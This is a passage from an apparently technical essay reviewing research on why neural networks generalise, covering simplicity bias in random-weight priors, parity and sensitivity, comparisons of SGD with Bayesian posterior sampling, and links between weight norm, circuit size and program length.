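Mingard and colleagues estimated the prior of their seven-input, ten-layer networks at several values of σ_w from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1 the prior was almost the same as that of a ReLU network, and it became more even as σ_w rose. They estimate that even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were 10^25 times more probable than the average function. But the average function has a probability of only 3 × 10^−39, so each of these simple functions would turn up about once in 30 trillion draws.

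They then trained the networks on 64 inputs and tested them on the other 64, from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 made many more errors than those with σ_w = 1. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. With σ_w = 1, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target, while with σ_w = 8 the functions were typically more complex.

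Both networks have the same architecture, number of weights and training method, and differ only in their starting weights, so a bound based on capacity is the same for both.

In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function more complex than a chosen limit. They first tried this on a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit 100 training examples. Its error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and grew steadily as they raised the limit further. The error of the network with σ_w = 1 hardly changed, because it almost never found complex functions even when the limit allowed them.

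### How strong the bias has to be

A network that makes simple functions 10^25 times more likely than average would seem to have all the bias it needs. It fails because there are so many complex functions. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so the probability of drawing some function of complexity K is about

P(K) ≈ 2^K × P(f).

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), the network is equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues observed this nearly flat distribution at σ_w = 1. It also follows from Zipf's law, because each doubling of the rank adds the same total probability, 1/128.

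If the bias is weaker, with P(f) proportional to 2^(−αK) for some α below 1, then P(K) grows as 2^((1−α)K), and complex functions take up nearly all of the probability. The table shows this for an idealised case with exactly 2^K functions at each complexity from 0 to 128.

| α | Probability of a function with complexity 28 or less |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | about 10^−15 |

Training data can make up for some of this. Each training example rules out about half of the most complex functions, since their answers are as good as random. In the idealised case, the most complex functions have a total weight of 2^(128(1−α)) before training, and m examples reduce it by a factor of 2^m. A target with complexity K_t has a weight of 2^(−αK_t), and it outweighs them once

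m > αK_t + 128(1 − α).

For a target of 20 bits, this requires 20 examples if α = 1, about 31 if α = 0.9, and 74 if α = 0.5. The estimate for σ_w = 8 corresponds to an α of about two thirds, so the same target requires about 56 of the 64 available examples. A more complex target requires more.

With only seven binary inputs, then, a slightly weaker bias makes little difference. But the 128 in the formula is the number of possible input combinations, which is far larger for realistic problems. With 20 binary inputs, it is about a million. A learner with α = 1 could then identify a 100-bit target from about 100 examples, while one with α = 0.9 would need about 105,000. This supports the view of Mingard and colleagues that the preference for simplicity must be strong enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions.

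A bias with α above 1 would cause the opposite problem by making complex functions hard to find even when they were needed to fit the data. Mingard and colleagues could not produce a much stronger bias to test this. When they reduced σ_w below 1, the tanh units behaved almost like linear ones, the bias became slightly weaker, and the networks predicted about as well as before.

### Predicting the result of training

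If the prior is what matters, we should be able to predict, without training a network, which functions it will find. Bayes' rule sets the probability of any function that misfits a training example to zero and rescales the prior probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits m independently drawn examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is about 0.1% for an error of 10% and 64 examples.

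Mingard and colleagues could not do this sum over 2^128 functions, so they grouped the functions by complexity. For each level, they took the five functions with the smallest errors they could find, averaged (1 − ε)^m over them, and multiplied the result by P(K). The average depends only on the target, and P(K) depends only on the random network. They compared the predictions with the functions that training produced for three targets and several training set sizes.

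The predictions were close to the results of training, but not exact. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two (0 would be a perfect match) averaged 0.27 for one value of σ_w and 0.28 for the other, compared with 2.26 between the results for the two values. In all but two cases, a statistical test showed that the predicted and actual complexities had different averages. The prior therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two networks, but not for all the effects of training.

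### Digits and photographs

Mingard and colleagues also trained tanh networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10, using all ten classes. The error on new images rose with σ_w and with the number of layers; adding layers makes a network more chaotic. With random weights, networks with a larger σ_w produced labellings with a higher critical sample ratio. When they replaced 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels with random ones, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank, as it had on complex Boolean targets.

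The pattern is the same as in the Boolean experiment, but the evidence is weaker. The image networks are too large for the Bayesian prediction, so nobody has checked whether the prior accounts for the errors. According to Mingard and colleagues, nobody had compared complexity measures on such images either. Plain fully connected networks are also far from the best architecture for photographs. Mingard and colleagues offer their account as an explanation of why networks generalise at all, and leave open why some generalise better than others.

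### Objections to the experiment

In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one referee rejected the paper twice because of its small Boolean networks, calling the setting "extremely unrealistic". This objection is not very strong, since even such a small network can easily overfit. Mingard and colleagues also repeated the Bayesian calculation for extremely wide networks and got similar results.

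Another referee argued that theorists already understand wide networks fairly well. An infinitely wide network is equivalent to a kernel method, which builds its predictions from a fixed set of patterns and learns some of them much more easily than others. It generalises well if a few of the easily learned patterns make up most of the target. Mingard and colleagues replied that this explains how a network has to match its data, but not why real data should match. The two accounts are compatible, and the simplicity account adds a reason for the match if real data are simple in the right sense.

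The Lempel-Ziv measure exaggerates the complexity of irregular strings, giving values of up to about 179 for strings of 128 bits. It is calculated by counting the distinct patterns in the string of outputs, once from left to right and once from right to left, and multiplying the average count by log2 of the length. In the bound, the constant a corrects for the exaggeration on average, with a value of about 128/179, or 0.7. Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other measures, the balance between 0s and 1s and the length of the shortest logical formula in a standard form. By both of these, too, networks with σ_w = 8 were much closer to a uniform draw than networks with σ_w = 1, so the result does not depend on a peculiarity of Lempel-Ziv. But all three measures could still be proxies for some other property.

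The most direct objection to the experiment is that σ_w may affect generalisation in some other way than through the prior. ReLU networks provide a control, because σ_w barely changes their prior. When Mingard and colleagues trained ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss, the loss function of the main experiment, the networks predicted about equally well at every σ_w, as we should expect if σ_w acts through the prior. With mean squared error, however, ReLU networks got worse as σ_w rose, although their prior barely changed, so something other than the prior affects generalisation under that loss. Mingard and colleagues attribute the decline to the scale of the outputs. Mean squared error has targets of exactly +1 or −1, and a network that starts with large weights reaches them with a smaller margin between the classes.

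The experiment shows that weakening the bias harms generalisation, but even with the control, it does not show whether the bias is towards short programs or towards functions that change little from one input to the next. The output of a chaotic tanh network is sensitive to small changes in the input. Sensitive functions tend to be complex, so raising σ_w changes both sensitivity and complexity.

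### Parity

The parity function returns 1 if its input contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A very short program can compute it by reading through the input and switching its answer at every 1. Parity is also as sensitive as a function can be, because changing any single bit changes the answer. It should therefore be common if networks with random weights favour functions with short programs, but very rare if they favour insensitive functions.

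De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2019), studied very wide ReLU networks with random weights that sort strings of n bits into two classes. They proved that, for large n, the nearest string in the other class is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away. If the bits are flipped at random, the number of flips needed to change the class grows in proportion to n, and it was about n/3 in their simulations. For strings of 10,000 bits, changing the class therefore takes an average of at least 13 well-chosen flips or about 3,300 random ones. For a function drawn uniformly from all possible functions, it takes about one well-chosen flip or two random ones.

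Flipping one of the n input bits of a network with random weights changes its output, before rounding to a class, by only about 1/√n of the output's typical size. Computing parity would require the output to change sign at every flip, so De Palma and colleagues conclude that parity's probability is exponentially small in n. They note that functions as insensitive to flips as those in their theorem have low Kolmogorov complexity, but that many functions with low Kolmogorov complexity are sensitive to flips. They also found that in tanh networks the distance from an input to the other class can shrink exponentially with the number of layers, which fits the poor performance of deep chaotic networks.

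Trained networks have the same difficulty. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on the parity of 16 of the 32 five-bit strings, and the networks did worse than guessing on the other 16. This makes sense if networks tend to give similar strings the same answer, because strings that differ in only one bit always have opposite parity. The networks did learn parity when they were trained on 100 of the 128 seven-bit strings.

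Two functions from the same experiments show the problem on a smaller scale. With the five-bit inputs in numerical order, one function has the outputs 0011 repeated eight times, and the other has 1001 repeated eight times. Both strings are very regular and contain equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The first function copies the second-to-last input, and the network learned it. The second returns 1 when the last two inputs are equal, which is a parity function of two inputs with the answers reversed. It did not appear in 10^8 random draws, and the trained network predicted it less well. The second function is more sensitive because it depends on two inputs rather than one. However, a single threshold unit also cannot compute it, just as it cannot compute "exclusive or", so this pair does not settle whether sensitivity itself is the cause.

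### Other accounts of what the bias favours

One alternative is that networks favour unbalanced functions, which give the same answer to most inputs. In 2019 Mingard and colleagues proved a result of this kind for the perceptron, a single threshold unit. If its weights are random and it has no constant term, the number of inputs to which it answers 1 is equally likely to take any possible value. It is therefore as likely to answer 1 to only one input as to exactly half of them, although far fewer functions are that unbalanced. In infinitely wide ReLU networks, each added layer strengthens the bias towards unbalanced functions.

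Lack of balance is only part of the explanation, however. Among functions with equally many 0s and 1s, the alternating function 0101... was much more common than average. The copying function and the two-input parity function are also balanced, yet the network produced them at very different frequencies.

Another description uses frequencies. If we write answers as +1 and −1, any Boolean function is a weighted sum of parity functions, each on its own subset of the inputs, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. The frequency of each parity function is the number of inputs in its subset, so copying one input has frequency 1 and parity on all n inputs has frequency n. The squares of the weights add up to 1, and the average frequency, weighted by these squares, equals the function's average sensitivity, which is the average number of single-bit flips that change its answer. For Boolean functions,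 a preference for low average frequency is therefore the same as a preference for low average sensitivity.

Neither is the same as a preference for short programs, although the three often agree. Constant functions are simple in every sense and typical random functions are complex in every sense, so the correlations that Valle-Pérez and colleagues found between different measures cannot distinguish between the accounts. Functions like parity can, because they have short programs but rarely arise from random weights. They count against the idea that P(f) is close to 2^(−K(f)) for all functions, but they are consistent with the bound of Dingle and colleagues, which allows simple outputs to be rare.

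The generalisation guarantee depends on a function's length in the prior's code, which is log2(1/P(f)) bits. A constant function is short in this code, and parity on many inputs is very long. A network can do well on real data only if the labels are short in this code, and having a short Python program is not enough. Labels for photographs probably meet this condition better than parity does, since small changes to a picture rarely change what it shows. A cryptographic cipher with a known key has a short program but is long in the prior's code, because every bit of its output depends on many bits of the input.

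The bias appears in more than one type of machine. In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink studied layered machines in which every node is a Boolean function of all the nodes below it. In his theory and computer experiments, the outputs become exponentially biased towards simple ones as the number of layers grows. Depth weakens the bias in chaotic tanh networks, so its effect depends on what each layer does to small differences between its inputs.

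In 2022, Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues studied transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and LSTMs, an older architecture for sequences. According to Mingard and colleagues, sensitivity, the measure of complexity used in the study, agreed well with other measures for both architectures. With random weights, these networks too tended to compute functions of low sensitivity. This is compatible with the finding of Goldblum and colleagues that GPT-2 with random weights hardly prefers repetitive sequences, because they measured the text that the model generates, and a model whose output changes little with its input can still generate text without repetition.

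## Whether gradient descent keeps that preference

The prior P(f) describes networks with random weights. Training starts from such weights but changes them, so it could produce a function that networks with random weights almost never compute.

Comparing two probabilities makes the question precise. The Bayesian posterior probability of a function f is the chance of getting f by drawing weights at random until the network fits the training set. Functions that fit have the same relative probabilities as they had under the prior. The optimiser probability of f is the share of random starting points from which training ends at f.

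The posterior depends on how much of weight space f fills, while the optimiser probability depends on where the slopes lead. A tiny region at the bottom of a long slope can attract more starting points than a much larger region behind a ridge. The two probabilities can therefore differ, but a theorem about random sampling shows that they don't have to agree exactly for the explanation to work.

### What random sampling would achieve

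*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) studies "guess and check", which draws weights at random until the network fits every training label. The paper assumes that some network, the teacher, labels all inputs correctly. Let p be the probability that random weights compute the teacher's function.

We can bound the chance of a bad result by comparing two parts of weight space. The weights that compute the teacher's function have a total probability of p, and they fit every training set. A function with an error above ε fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, so all such functions together keep, on average, at most that much of the prior. Among the weights that fit, the average share with an error above ε is therefore at most

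(1 − ε)^N / p.

This is below δ as soon as

N ≥ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Buzaglo and colleagues count guesses to reach almost the same formula, with 3 ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). The search needs about 1/p guesses to find the teacher's function, so it effectively chooses from a list of about 1/p functions drawn before using the data.

Next they show that p is surprisingly large if the teacher is narrow. Suppose each weight takes one of Q equally likely values, including zero. Suppose also that the network has 100 inputs, one layer of 100 hidden units and one output, and that the teacher has only ten hidden units. The network computes the teacher's function if ten of its hidden units copy the teacher's weights and the other 90 have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those 90 units can take any value. This fixes 1,000 incoming weights and 100 outgoing weights out of 10,100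 in total, so p is at least Q^−1100.

With Q = 4, an error of 10% and δ = 0.05, about 15,300 examples are enough. A capacity bound that counts every weight would require 140,000. Doubling the network's width raises the requirement to only 16,700, while the capacity bound doubles.

The saving is smaller in deeper networks, because each copied unit must also have zero weights on its inputs from the surplus units in the layer below. Giving every unit an adjustable scale factor restores most of the saving, because setting that one factor to zero switches off the whole unit.

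Buzaglo and colleagues also worked out how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the error of real networks on ImageNet. For ResNet-18, a standard image network with an error of about 30%, the teacher would have an eighth as many channels in each layer and about 241,000 weights. Nobody knows whether such a teacher exists, and even if it does, ordinary training might not find it.

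We can also use the formula for N to work out how closely training must imitate random sampling. If training finds every function at most C times as often as sampling does, a bad result becomes at most C times as likely, and ln C / ε more examples make up for it. With an error ε of 10%, a factor of 1,000 requires only 69 more examples. The guarantee is lost only if training regularly reaches functions that sampling would almost never find.

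### Comparing training with sampling

Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so its steps are noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) studies SGD with a constant step size, which moves to an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of the points it visits approximates the posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample the posterior if its noise had the right strength, was equal in all directions and stayed constant. Real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so we need experiments to find out how closely SGD's samples match the posterior.

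In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis estimated both probabilities. They trained a network with two layers of 1,024 ReLU units to separate even from odd digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each function by its answers on 100 test images, which allows 2^100 functions, or about 10^30. They trained from a million random starting points, stopped each run once the network fitted the training set, and counted how often each function appeared. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million functions from the Gaussian process for infinitely wide networks.

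The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and posterior sampling. The probabilities that the two methods gave each of these functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Functions found by both methods accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for sampling.

The two probabilities also correlated well for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, for an LSTM on film reviews and for a small network on measurements of the ionosphere. Four other optimisers gave similar results. With cross-entropy loss the two agreed less closely, perhaps because estimating the posterior then required a further approximation.

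The match is less remarkable than the figure of 10^30 makes it seem. Both methods classify nearly all the test images correctly, so the functions they find differ only in a few errors. In the same experiments, errors on different images were roughly independent, so a function's probability is close to the product of separate probabilities for each image. The agreement therefore mostly means that training and sampling tend to misclassify the same images. Even so, the agreement would be a strange coincidence if training's preference were unrelated to the prior.

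The agreement broke down when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions that both methods found still covered 99.3% of the posterior, but only 24.3% of the training runs. SGD had an average error of 13.4%, against 5.8% for sampling. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* attributes this to a weaker bias in the posterior. When no small group of functions dominates, other influences on training matter more, and here they made the predictions worse.

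### Random search on real networks

A Gaussian process only approximates a finite network, whereas guess and check samples the finite network itself. In 2023 Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check generalised about as well as SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that don't.

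The method works only for tiny data sets, because the number of guesses it needs grows exponentially with the code length of the labels. For 10,000 MNIST labels, estimates by Valle-Pérez and colleagues imply about 2^2100 guesses. Chiang and colleagues could apply the method to a few dozen examples at most.

Peleg and Hein disputed the result in 2024, arguing that it depended on how Chiang and colleagues had initialised the networks and normalised the loss. In their own experiments, with two classes and up to 32 examples, SGD did better than random search. Widening the networks improved SGD but not random search. In 2026, however, Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang used methods from molecular simulation to study larger data sets, and found that typical networks with a low training loss often predicted at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD.

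Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied convolutional networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, nearly all in fully connected layers, and restricted each weight to +1 or −1. To avoid guessing, they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. Each visit to a combination of training and test accuracy adds a penalty that makes the walk less likely to return there. Eventually the walk visits all combinations about equally often, and the accumulated penalties show how many networks have each combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

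The table gives test accuracies for their basic network. "Typical fit" is the most common accuracy among all networks that fit the training data.

| Data set and training images | Typical fit | Gradient descent on all examples | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
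| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Even without gradients, a network picked at random from those that fit 600 digits does very well compared with guessing, which would get 10% right. This supports the volume hypothesis. But gradient descent does better still, by 5 to 14 percentage points across all the networks tested with 600 images.

Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the gap generally shrinks as the data grow. That is true in percentage points, but less clear for the ratio of the error rates. With 30 MNIST images, the typical fit made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. These results do not establish that gradient descent's advantage would disappear with enough data.

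Restricting weights to +1 and −1 may also put random sampling at a disadvantage. In the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues, wide networks match narrow ones by switching off their surplus units, but a network without zero weights cannot do this directly.

### Training without noise

If gradient descent does contribute something, one candidate is the noise from random batches, which many researchers thought steered SGD towards solutions that generalise. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed this noise by training a ResNet-18 with every step computed from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They made successive changes to the training procedure until its test accuracy matched SGD's.

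| Training procedure | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 95.70% |
| All images in every step, otherwise the same settings | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many steps and a new learning-rate schedule | 87.36% |
| Also a limit on the size of the gradient | 93.85% |
| Also a penalty on large gradients and a doubled learning rate | 95.54% |
| The same penalty on smaller blocks of images | 95.68% |

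Much of the initial 20-point gap came from poor optimisation. With the original settings, the noiseless method took only 300 steps, compared with 117,000 for SGD, and did not fit the training data well.

The penalty is more relevant to the question of bias, because earlier theoretical work had shown that SGD with a finite step size behaves roughly as if it penalised large gradients on each small batch. Geiping and colleagues added this penalty explicitly, and together with the higher learning rate it reduced the error from about 6.2% to 4.3%. Adding it to ordinary SGD made almost no difference, as we would expect if SGD already had the same effect.

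These runs still cropped and flipped the images at random. When Geiping and colleagues instead used a fixed set of ten altered copies of each image, training without any randomness reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same set.

So noise is not necessary, but the experiment does not show that networks generalise without any bias from training. The researchers put part of that bias back by hand, and the noiseless method is still gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues also found no benefit from noise. Gradient descent on all examples had a higher average accuracy than SGD in 16 of their 18 comparisons.

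### Evidence for a bias of gradient descent itself

Linear classifiers provide a simple example of a preference that comes from training. Many straight lines may separate two groups of points, and random sampling could return any of them. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the logistic loss, without any explicit penalty, gradually approaches the line with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest points.

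*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some cases random search fails where gradient descent succeeds. The task is to recover a matrix, a table of numbers, from a few weighted sums of its entries. The matrix has low rank; at rank one, for instance, every row is a multiple of the same row. The learner is a neural network with linear units, so it represents its answer as a product of weight matrices. In the paper's experiments, the matrix had 25 entries and the learner received 15 weighted sums.

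When the layers are very wide, the entries of a random product behave like independent random numbers. The measurements then give no information about the rest of the matrix, so a random network that fits them predicts no better than one drawn without looking at the data. Gradient descent from small starting weights still recovers the matrix. Other researchers had proved this for two linear layers.

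Making the network deeper has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so if the true matrix has rank one, nearly every deep network that fits the measurements recovers it. Alexander and colleagues proved that with d layers, the chance of failure shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

The result about width is compatible with that of Buzaglo and colleagues. The sample size their guarantee requires grows slowly with the width of the network, so with a fixed amount of data it also stops holding for wide enough networks. The width result is also compatible with the good predictions of infinitely wide networks on MNIST. Such networks rely on similarities between inputs, and digits resemble each other, whereas the matrix task tests the learner on measurements that have nothing in common with the training ones. The theorem covers only certain activation functions, which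 do not include ReLU, and assumes a fixed tolerance for errors on the training data.

Another objection is that infinitely wide networks are the wrong comparison because they do not learn features, the intermediate quantities a network computes to reach its answer. A forum comment titled *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes* argues that such networks learn Boolean functions roughly as one would fit a polynomial, and that ordinary deep learning probably does better because it can build up intermediate variables. It describes the underlying calculation as only loosely worked out. It also argues more generally that local search and sampling from the posterior are completely different learning algorithms, so the success of one is little evidence about the other. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues had already found larger differences between SGD and sampling when they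 approximated the posterior of finite networks.

The optimiser's settings also affect generalisation. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the error on MNIST from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate brought it back down to 2.14%. The architecture and the prior stayed the same, so the prior cannot explain these differences. According to the paper, the prior explains why the error falls from 50%, the rate for guessing, to around 2%, while the optimiser accounts for the last percentage point or so. This is reasonable for MNIST, but the optimiser may contribute more on harder tasks, a possibility the paper also raises.

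### Observations that would separate the views

The experiment by Pakman and colleagues would be more decisive with several thousand training images. If the prior accounts for nearly all generalisation, the typical fit and the trained network should then have about the same error rate. If the typical fit still makes twice as many errors, gradient descent must be adding a preference of its own.

Width provides another test of the volume hypothesis, under which widening a network should affect random sampling and training in similar ways. In the matrix task, widening ruins sampling but doesn't harm training. The evidence for image classifiers conflicts. Peleg and Hein found that width helped only SGD, while Pakman and colleagues found that doubling the width of a layer slightly improved the typical fit on MNIST at every data size.

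For larger networks, researchers can estimate the volume of the region around a single trained solution. Earlier studies compared these regions with those around "poisoned" solutions, which also fit extra examples with wrong labels. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) instead uses solutions trained on extra examples with correct labels. It points out that a single region may be small even if the volume hypothesis is true, provided many separate regions generalise equally well. A small region around one good solution is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis.

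The clearest evidence against the prior as the main cause would be a realistic task that trained networks regularly solve but random samples from the same finite networks do not. Practical sampling methods may not be able to provide this evidence. The forum comment notes that a sampler that changes the weights a little at a time would probably settle near its starting point in any practical amount of time, much as SGD does. If its results matched SGD's, the reason could be that both search locally.

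## Weight norm, circuit size and program length

Simplicity could also come from weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training update. Engineers usually train large networks with it. It tends to improve predictions, and on some small tasks it makes a network generalise long after it has memorised its training data, an effect called grokking. If small weights implied a short program, weight decay would favour short programs.

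Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link between weight norm and program length for looped transformers. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly until it outputs a halt signal. Musat's version also gains one position of working memory with each pass, so it can compute anything a computer can. Its weights are multiples of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size.

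For a network with weights w, take the sum of |w|^p and divide it by δ^p. The power p can be any number from 1 upwards, and p = 2 gives the sum of squares that ordinary weight decay penalises. Let N(f) be the smallest value of this scaled norm among all such networks that compute the function f. The theorem is that

N(f) ~ K(f) / log2 K(f),

which means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows.

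Every non-zero weight has size at least δ and so adds at least 1 to the scaled norm. The scaled norm is therefore never smaller than the number of non-zero weights, and it equals that number if they all have size δ. In effect, the theorem is about how many non-zero weights a function needs.

### From weights to a program and back

To turn a network with m non-zero weights into a program, we first delete every neuron that has no non-zero incoming weight. This leaves at most about m neurons, so no weight matrix has many more than m rows or columns. Giving the row and column of each non-zero weight would take about 2 log2 m bits per weight. Recording how many non-zero weights each row contains lets us give only the columns, which takes log2 m bits per weight. The row counts and the values of the weights add a number of bits proportional to m. This list, together with a fixed program that simulates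 a looped transformer, is a program for f. With a million non-zero weights, the columns take about 20 million bits.

In the other direction, we want a network that runs a given n-bit program. A fixed-precision weight can store only a few bits in its value but many more in its position. Musat uses a large square matrix whose entries are all 0 or δ, and encodes the program in the positions of the non-zero entries. A few non-zero entries can be arranged in a large matrix in so many ways that, for very long programs, each non-zero entry carries nearly log2 n bits.

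The network also has to read the pattern. It keeps one counter for the current row and another for the current column. Multiplying the matrix by the column counter selects a column, and a layer of ReLU units lets through only the entry in the current row. After reading the whole matrix, the network puts the decoded program into its working memory and runs it using a fixed set of weights that simulate a universal computer. For long programs, the counters and the simulator need far fewer weights than the pattern.

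The convergence is slow. For a program of a billion bits, K / log2 K is about 33 million, but the matrix in the proof has about 97 million non-zero entries, and the network must read more than a trillion entries to decode it. A ratio that tends to 1 also allows large absolute differences. If one function has a complexity of 1,000,000 bits and another has a complexity of 1,001,000 bits, the theorem does not determine which has the smaller norm, although Solomonoff's weights favour the first by a factor of 2^1000.

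### Weight decay as compression

Since a small norm gives a short program, the description-length bound applies. Write s for the scaled norm of a looped transformer that always halts and fits n training examples perfectly. With probability at least 1 − ε, every such network satisfies

test error ≤ (s log2 s + Cs + ln(1/ε)) / n,

where C is a constant. Zero weights add nothing to s, so the bound does not depend on the size of the network. For 1,000 weights of size δ and 50,000 examples, the first term contributes about 20 percentage points, and the second could easily contribute as much.

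The bound is much weaker for ordinary weights. With p = 2, one weight of size 100δ counts as much as 10,000 weights of size δ, although describing it takes only a few more bits than describing one weight of size δ. A network with high-precision weights can therefore have a very large scaled norm and a vacuous bound, even if it has a short description under a better code.

Musat also shows when a norm penalty is equivalent to compression. In a variant of Hinton and van Camp's two-part message, the sender transmits a program instead of the weights, then the data encoded using the program's predictions. Suppose training minimises the number of bits for the data plus the scaled norm times a penalty strength. If that strength is about log2 of the length of the shortest possible message, the best network computes a function whose message is almost as short, with the ratio of the two lengths tending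 to 1.

The penalty works because it counts the bits needed to write the address of each non-zero weight. If the shortest message has a million bits, the penalty is about 20 bits for each weight of size δ. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest message, but a rough guess is enough, because doubling the guess raises the penalty per weight only from 20 bits to 21.

These results concern the global optimum, and Musat does not analyse how training would reach it. No training method can reach it for every string. If an algorithm could always find the smallest-norm network, we could use it to estimate K closely enough to derive the contradiction used to prove that K is uncomputable.

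Weight decay also cannot fully explain generalisation, since the image classifier of Zhang and colleagues predicted well without any explicit regulariser. Musat replies that other aspects of training, such as gradient noise and early stopping, also favour small norms. This is true of some simple models. In linear classification, for example, gradient descent approaches the widest-margin line, which is also the line with the smallest weights for a given margin. For large networks, however, we would need evidence that training gets close to the smallest norm.

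### Random weights in looped transformers

Musat's theorem does not give looped transformers with random weights a preference for short programs. Suppose we draw every weight independently from the same distribution and make the network larger and larger, adjusting the distribution as we go. The outcome depends on the average number of non-zero weights:

- **If it grows without limit**, the probability of drawing a network with a norm below any fixed value goes to zero.
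- **If it stays finite**, almost every network produces no output at all, whatever its input. A few connections scattered among ever more neurons almost never join up into a path that leads to an output.

We cannot instead give each function a probability that falls exponentially with its smallest norm, because the probabilities would add up to infinity. The norm grows more slowly than K, while the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of K.

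The bias that Mingard and colleagues measured in networks without loops may therefore not carry over to looped ones. Musat leaves open whether distributions with an unlimited number of non-zero weights could favour short programs in another way. A large norm does not rule this out, because a network can have many non-zero weights that do not affect the function it computes.

### Circuits instead of programs

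Unlike looped networks, most networks pass each input through a fixed number of layers once, which makes them more like circuits than programs. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates the weights of such networks to circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in a circuit.

A small circuit always gives a short program. By Jacot's count, there are at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, so about 21,500 bits are enough to describe any circuit of 1,000 gates. The converse is false, because a program of a few hundred bits can apply the same rule a billion times, while a circuit that follows the same steps needs separate gates for each of them. The forum comment *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes* gives this as a reason to think a precise correspondence with circuits is more likely than one with programs.

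Jacot studies ResNets, in which each layer adds a correction to the values it receives. In a simplified version of his measure, R, each weight contributes its absolute size multiplied by the effect that a small change in it has on the output, and R is the sum of these contributions. We can prune the network by deleting connections at random, keeping those with large contributions more often and scaling up the remaining weights to compensate. To keep the typical error at ε, we need only about R²/ε² connections, however large the original network was. If R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections. A circuit can then simulate the pruned network. The rigorous proof needs a more complicated version of R.

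Jacot also turns circuits into ResNets. If true is +1 and false is −1, the minimum of two numbers acts as AND, the maximum acts as OR, and changing the sign acts as NOT. A few ReLU units can compute each of these operations, which also work for numbers between −1 and +1.

Converting a circuit into a ResNet and back can roughly square the number of gates, so minimising R guarantees only a circuit of up to about the square of the smallest size. If 1,000 gates are enough, the resulting circuit could have a million. Describing it would take about 41 million bits, and the same guarantee of generalisation would require about 1,900 times as many examples as for the 1,000-gate circuit. Jacot suspects that this worst case arises only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular.

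His norm also measures smoothness. A step function can be computed with a simple comparison, but its norm is infinite because it jumps. A function with a small norm is therefore both easy to compute and not very sensitive to small changes in its input. The experiments with random weights also did not clearly separate these two properties.

The most original part of Jacot's argument concerns functions for which halving the approximation error takes more than four times as many gates in a circuit. A circuit can approximate the average of many such functions by computing a random sample of them. Halving the sampling error takes only four times as many samples, so the average is at most a constant factor harder to compute than the functions themselves. The set of functions below a given complexity is therefore approximately convex, where a convex set is one that contains the averages of its members.

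Language models seem to be well within this regime. In one set of measurements, their test error fell in proportion to N^−0.095, where N is the amount of training data, so halving the error would take about 1,500 times as much data.

Convexity is encouraging because a convex optimisation problem has no local minimum that is worse than the global one. But gradient descent changes weights rather than functions, and R is not convex in the weights. Jacot reports promising preliminary work on this problem but gives no proof that training finds a small circuit. Ordinary weight decay also penalises a different quantity from R.

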